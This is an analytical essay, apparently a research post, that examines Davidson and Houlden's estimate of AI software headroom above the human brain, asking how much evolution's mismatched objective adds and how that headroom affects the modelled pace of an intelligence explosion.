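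The estimated saving depends heavily on what counts as a piece of data. If people take in ten pieces per second and their lifetime computation stays at 1e24 FLOP, the saving falls to a factor of about 1,200. At 100 pieces per second, it falls to about 20. This uncertainty alone therefore spans nearly all of Davidson and Houlden's range of 10 to 100,000.

A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't seem to hold for brains. If it did, a language model with 250 million parameters, trained on 8 billion tokens, would learn as much as a person does in 30 years. Such a model writes fluent sentences but can't do anything like a person's work, so the brain must get far more out of each piece of data than the formula allows. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain's architecture might follow a completely different rule, but they still find it very plausible that the brain is short of data.

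Brain size may be part of the explanation. *The sample efficiency black hole* points out that larger models learn more from each example, and that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the brain's number of synapses. On that basis, 10 to 100 times as many parameters might make AI as data-efficient as people. But the Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for parameters and data, so no number of extra parameters can make up for missing data. Either a different formula holds for brains or something besides size makes people quick learners.

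None of this has much to do with what brains were selected for. Davidson and Houlden attribute the shortage of data to biology, because animals don't live for thousands of years. An animal with little time to learn needs a brain that learns as much as possible from limited experience, even if that brain is larger than would be optimal under the Chinchilla scaling laws. A species selected for proving theorems would also have been short of data, so it would have needed the same kind of brain.

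### Which gains come from the mismatch

Davidson and Houlden don't list objective mismatch as a factor. To find out how much of their headroom the mismatch could explain, we have to look at the cause of each gain.

The quality of teaching material depends on who writes it. Davidson and Houlden expect AI to produce much better lessons, including demonstrations of superhuman work. A brain designed for research would benefit from these as well. The highest values in the range may also be hard to reach. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* explains that today's methods for improving data draw on what people already know, and that AI above human level will have to produce better data itself.

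The physical constraints come from living tissue. Signals travel slowly between distant parts of the brain, and each synapse changes only in response to what happens near it. Unlike language models, brains also can't use the same connection strengths in several places. The limits on coordination are mostly physical too. People have to put their thoughts into words, but copies of an AI system might exchange their internal states directly. That would let a team do more without making each member learn more efficiently.

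The share of a person's learning that is relevant to their field looks more closely related to the mismatch, but it depends on how they spend their time rather than on how the brain evolved. Davidson and Houlden reason that an expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on focused study, which gives a factor of 3. They think the share is probably much smaller over a lifetime that also includes poetry and history. The same expert would learn more about machine learning by skipping the poetry, with no change to the brain, and AI developers get this gain by choosing what to train on. Selection did shape the motives that pull people away from their work, but even perfect motives would not remove the need for sleep.

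Differences between people are a better candidate. Davidson and Houlden suggest that combining the best mutations, then making more changes of the same kind, might raise human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. They estimate that doubling the computation in lifetime learning is worth about 30 points, so 100 points corresponds to

2^(100/30) ≈ 10

The result depends heavily on the number of points per doubling. At 15 points, it would be about 100. Nobody can check the result either, because 100 points is more than six standard deviations, far more than psychologists designed the scale to measure.

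Whether this factor is a product of the mismatch depends on why the best variants are not already universal. Erdil argues that large differences survive in skills that mattered little to fitness, which would make the mismatch the cause. If a variant improves reasoning but lowers fertility, selection for reproduction kept it rare, and the mismatch is again the cause. But if people differ because each carries a few harmful mutations, the cause is weak search, and removing those mutations would probably raise both fitness and research ability. Davidson and Houlden don't say how much of the gain comes from each cause.

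The remaining candidate is fundamental improvement to the learning algorithm. Davidson and Houlden cite a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began, as a sign that evolution misses good designs. They add that the genome is too small to describe a very complicated algorithm, and that AI could have knowledge written into it instead of learning it. The nerve is an example of weak search and the genome's size is a physical constraint, so neither has anything to do with evolution having the wrong target. But Davidson later described this factor as covering all the other possible improvements, so any gain from the mismatch would belong here if anywhere.

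The table shows what these ranges imply if the mismatch causes more or less of them.

| Gains due to the mismatch | Range | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| All of relevant learning, differences between people and fundamental improvements | 27 to 3,000 times | 1.4 to 3.5 |
| All of the last two | 9 to 300 times | 1 to 2.5 |
| Half of the last two, counted in OOMs | 3 to 17 times | 0.5 to 1.2 |

The top row is too high because it includes the relevant-learning factor, which doesn't come from how brains evolved. Even the middle row makes no allowance for harmful mutations or missed designs. The bottom row's discount of one half is arbitrary, but some discount of this kind is necessary. With that discount, the mismatch adds about one OOM of headroom, roughly what the earlier budget model gives for a brain that uses a tenth of its resources for research.

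### Double counting

Multiplying the factors is correct only if each gain is still fully available after the others. Several of them overlap.

Studying for 24 hours a day instead of eight would triple the relevant data, which would also make the brain less undertrained. By the Chinchilla formula, tripling the data reduces the remaining gain from 80,000 times to about 11,000, so multiplying the full 80,000 by another 3 counts the extra study twice. Replacing the brain's local learning with something like gradient descent could also be counted twice, as freedom from a physical constraint and as a fundamental improvement. The differences between people overlap with the fundamental improvements too, since variants that make people learn faster presumably do so partly by changing the learning algorithm. If they did so entirely by changing the algorithm, the high ends of those two factors would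 together give a gain of 30 times, not 300.

The raw range of 4 to 14 OOMs is also suspect on purely statistical grounds, because the total reaches either end only if all seven factors are at their lowest values or all are at their highest. If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, counted in OOMs, the total averages about 9 OOMs and probably lies between 7 and 11. Davidson and Houlden's range of 4 to 10 is centered on 7, about 2 OOMs below that average. That seems a reasonable allowance for the overlaps, though they did not derive it this way.

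Adding the mismatch to the list as an eighth factor risks double counting, because two of the seven factors already include improvements that selection for research might have made. Someone who thinks the ranges for those two factors are too low could raise the top of the range for fundamental improvements from 30 to 300, which would add 1 OOM to the raw maximum. Adding a separate factor of 10 on top of that would count the mismatch twice.

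### From headroom to the pace of progress

More headroom lets progress continue for longer. Whether progress also speeds up depends on the returns parameter r, the number of times software doubles in quality when cumulative research input doubles. When AI does the research, better software also increases research input, so each doubling in quality takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1.

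Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch AI's finding that the efficiency of training computer vision systems doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of research input. They raise the 1.4 to 4 because better training also produces more capable models, and because developers keep improving models after the main training. They then lower it to 1.7 because their scenario holds computing power fixed, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to get worse as the easy ideas run out. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

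Their model then makes r fall steadily to zero at the effective limits. If r₀ is the starting value, X the distance to the limits in OOMs and x the progress made so far,

r = r₀(1 − x/X)

Acceleration ends when r reaches 1, at x = X(1 − 1/r₀). When r₀ is 1.2, that is one sixth of the way to X.

| Starting r | Acceleration if limits are 11 OOMs away | If limits are 12 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | None |
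| 1.2 | 1.8 OOMs | 2.0 OOMs |
| 2.4 | 6.4 OOMs | 7.0 OOMs |
| 3.6 | 7.9 OOMs | 8.7 OOMs |

If the mismatch adds 1 OOM of headroom that the original estimate left out, total progress grows by 1 OOM, but the accelerating part grows by only 0.17 OOM at the median value of r. In Davidson and Houlden's units, an OOM is about a year of AI progress at recent rates. Most of that extra year's worth would come while progress was slowing down.

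The extra OOM has an even smaller effect on the highest speed. In the model, each doubling of software doubles the pace of progress p(1 − 1/r) times, where p has a median of 0.3 and allows for the diminishing returns to many researchers working at once. With r starting at 1.2 and four doublings per OOM, progress at its fastest is about 15 percent quicker than at the start. The extra OOM adds one or two percentage points. Nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, which Davidson and Houlden estimate at 8 times the recent pace of software progress, with a range of 2 to 32.

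Headroom matters much more at higher values of r. If r starts at 2.4, the pace increases seven- to eightfold before peaking if the limits are 11 OOMs away, and about ninefold if they are 12 OOMs away. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues more generally that higher limits give progress more time to accelerate and so reach a higher top speed. In this model, that is true only if r starts above 1, which Davidson and Houlden consider about 60 percent likely.

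Headroom also affects the starting value of r. Davidson and Houlden lowered it from 1.7 to 1.2 by assuming that the limits were about 10 OOMs away and that software would advance by 3 OOMs by 2030, which reduces r by 3 × 1.7/10, or 0.51. If the limits are 11 OOMs away, r falls by 0.46 and starts at about 1.24. Acceleration then lasts for 2.3 OOMs out of 12, instead of 2.0. With both effects counted, the extra OOM of headroom adds about half an OOM of acceleration, which is still less than the full OOM it adds to total progress.

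This all depends on the assumption that r falls in a straight line, which Davidson and Houlden say could easily be wrong in either direction. If r stayed at 1.2 until software was within an OOM of its limits, progress would accelerate over nearly the whole distance, and each extra OOM of headroom would add a full OOM of accelerating progress. But returns might collapse far from the limits, perhaps because later improvements require enormous experiments. In that case software would never reach the headroom that the mismatch adds.

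Progress can also stop accelerating for a reason unrelated to r. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies the generation time, which is how long AI takes to build a better AI. This probably has a minimum, because training runs and experiments take time. If each generation improves AI by a fixed percentage and generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a steady exponential, even with many OOMs of headroom left. More headroom would then make the fast growth last longer without making it faster.

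### How much the forecast changes

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times, drawing the input values at random from their ranges. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten.

Davidson reran the model with the cap raised from 10 to 16 OOMs above the brain. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of more than ten years rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years in four months rose from about zero to 10 percent. The model treats every distance in the range as equally likely, so raising the cap by 6 OOMs raises the average by 3. A mismatch worth 1 OOM would presumably move these results by only a few percentage points. It would matter most for the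 extreme outcomes, because software approaches its limits only in those.

### Objections to the ranges

One reader objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. Davidson and Houlden put the gain from fundamental improvements at 3 to 30 times, and the reader asked why not 300 times, or 3 million. The known limits of physics hardly restrict the figure. The reader raised the same objection to the figure for better teaching material and worried that casual readers would take the formal presentation as a sign of strong evidence.

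Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that most of the paper is about estimating its inputs. But he agreed that the range for fundamental improvements was especially poorly grounded. He had asked various people how AI might learn more efficiently than the brain and how large they guessed each gain would be, then had others review the answers. He accepted that the true uncertainty was wider than the model's, which would put more probability on very dramatic outcomes. The published paper now says that estimating the distance to the limits involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

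Davidson did not accept that the paper contains no evidence about the limits. He argued that readers can see where the figures for undertraining, relevant learning and differences between people come from, and that the interviews turned up several large improvements when they could have turned up none. This is a fair defence of the list as a whole, but it is less convincing for the mismatch, because he had the least evidence for the factor most likely to contain it. Interviews can reveal that experts think a better learning algorithm is possible, but the experts have no more data than anyone else on how much better the brain would be if it had been selected for research.

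Past progress is a rough check on how much headroom there is. Davidson and Houlden mention that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and that Epoch AI did not find much larger gains over any period. They treat this as a reason to doubt that the limits to such gains are very distant. A reader pointed out that these gains come from reaching a fixed ability with less computation, and that one would expect more room for raising ability with computation fixed. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument.

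The reader also noted that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) between 1969 and 2005, so improvements on this scale happen. Davidson answered that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced. He estimated that the brain performs about 5e13 FLOP per joule and that ordinary computing could in principle reach 3e19, almost 6 OOMs more. Selection strongly favored saving energy, so even a trait under strong selection can end up very far from what physics allows. Large headroom above the brain is therefore weak evidence that selection had the wrong target.

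Another critic argued that improving schools would do little to reduce the total learning a person needs. The critic thought children would spend at least a tenth of their first ten years building a basic understanding of the world, and that evolution had already made the first couple of years highly efficient. If one year in 30 can't be shortened, improving the other 29 can reduce the total by a factor of at most 30, or 1.5 OOMs. That would rule out the larger estimates for relevant learning and better teaching combined, at least for a learner that has to get from nothing to human level. It wouldn't limit how far the learner could go beyond that. Others replied that humans have changed too recently for evolution to have finished improving how they learn.

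### Other estimates

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the total distance at about 12 OOMs. It assumes that training a future GPT-6 would take 1e29 FLOP, 5 OOMs more than a human life, and adds 4 to 10 OOMs above the brain. *Three types of intelligence explosion* also gives 12, of which 7 lie above the brain. Both take the distance above the brain from Davidson and Houlden's 2025 estimate, so their agreement with it is not independent evidence. The difference between 11 and 12 OOMs comes entirely from the assumed training compute.

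Older forecasts instead used the brain to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method to Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010 from the number of operations a brain performs, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In 2020, Cotra's biological anchors method gave a median of 2050. Davidson's earlier model estimated the training requirement in the same way and predicted 2040, but with newer data on computing power and algorithms it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

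Cotra adjusted for the difference between brains and machines in the opposite direction from the mismatch argument. She assumed that an AI system able to transform the economy would need about ten times as much computation per second as a brain, because human engineers might not match evolution's design. She was judging what developers could build within a few decades, so there could still be a great deal of headroom in the long run. Besides an estimate based on a human lifetime, she included one based on the computation done by all the animal brains in evolutionary history, about 1e41 FLOP, as a guide to what it might take to find a good learner by blind search. Someone who thinks that evolution was searching for the wrong thing could expect a search aimed at research to need less computation, but her method doesn't estimate how much less.

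*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* drops the brain as a guide to when AI will match people. It considers the brain-based method's record surprisingly good, but judges that by 2025 the trend in how long a coding task AI can complete had become better evidence. For progress after AI matches people, it concentrates on research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments, whereas Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on trends in efficiency. Focusing on research taste avoids guessing how much of the brain is useful for research, although the model's simulations still need an upper limit on ability.

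*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives no figure for that limit but distinguishes several possible limits. The best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible learner on the same hardware, and a system might run out of suitable training data before reaching either. The mismatch argument is about the best possible learner. If AI developers keep to neural networks trained by gradient descent, they could run out of improvements well before matching it.
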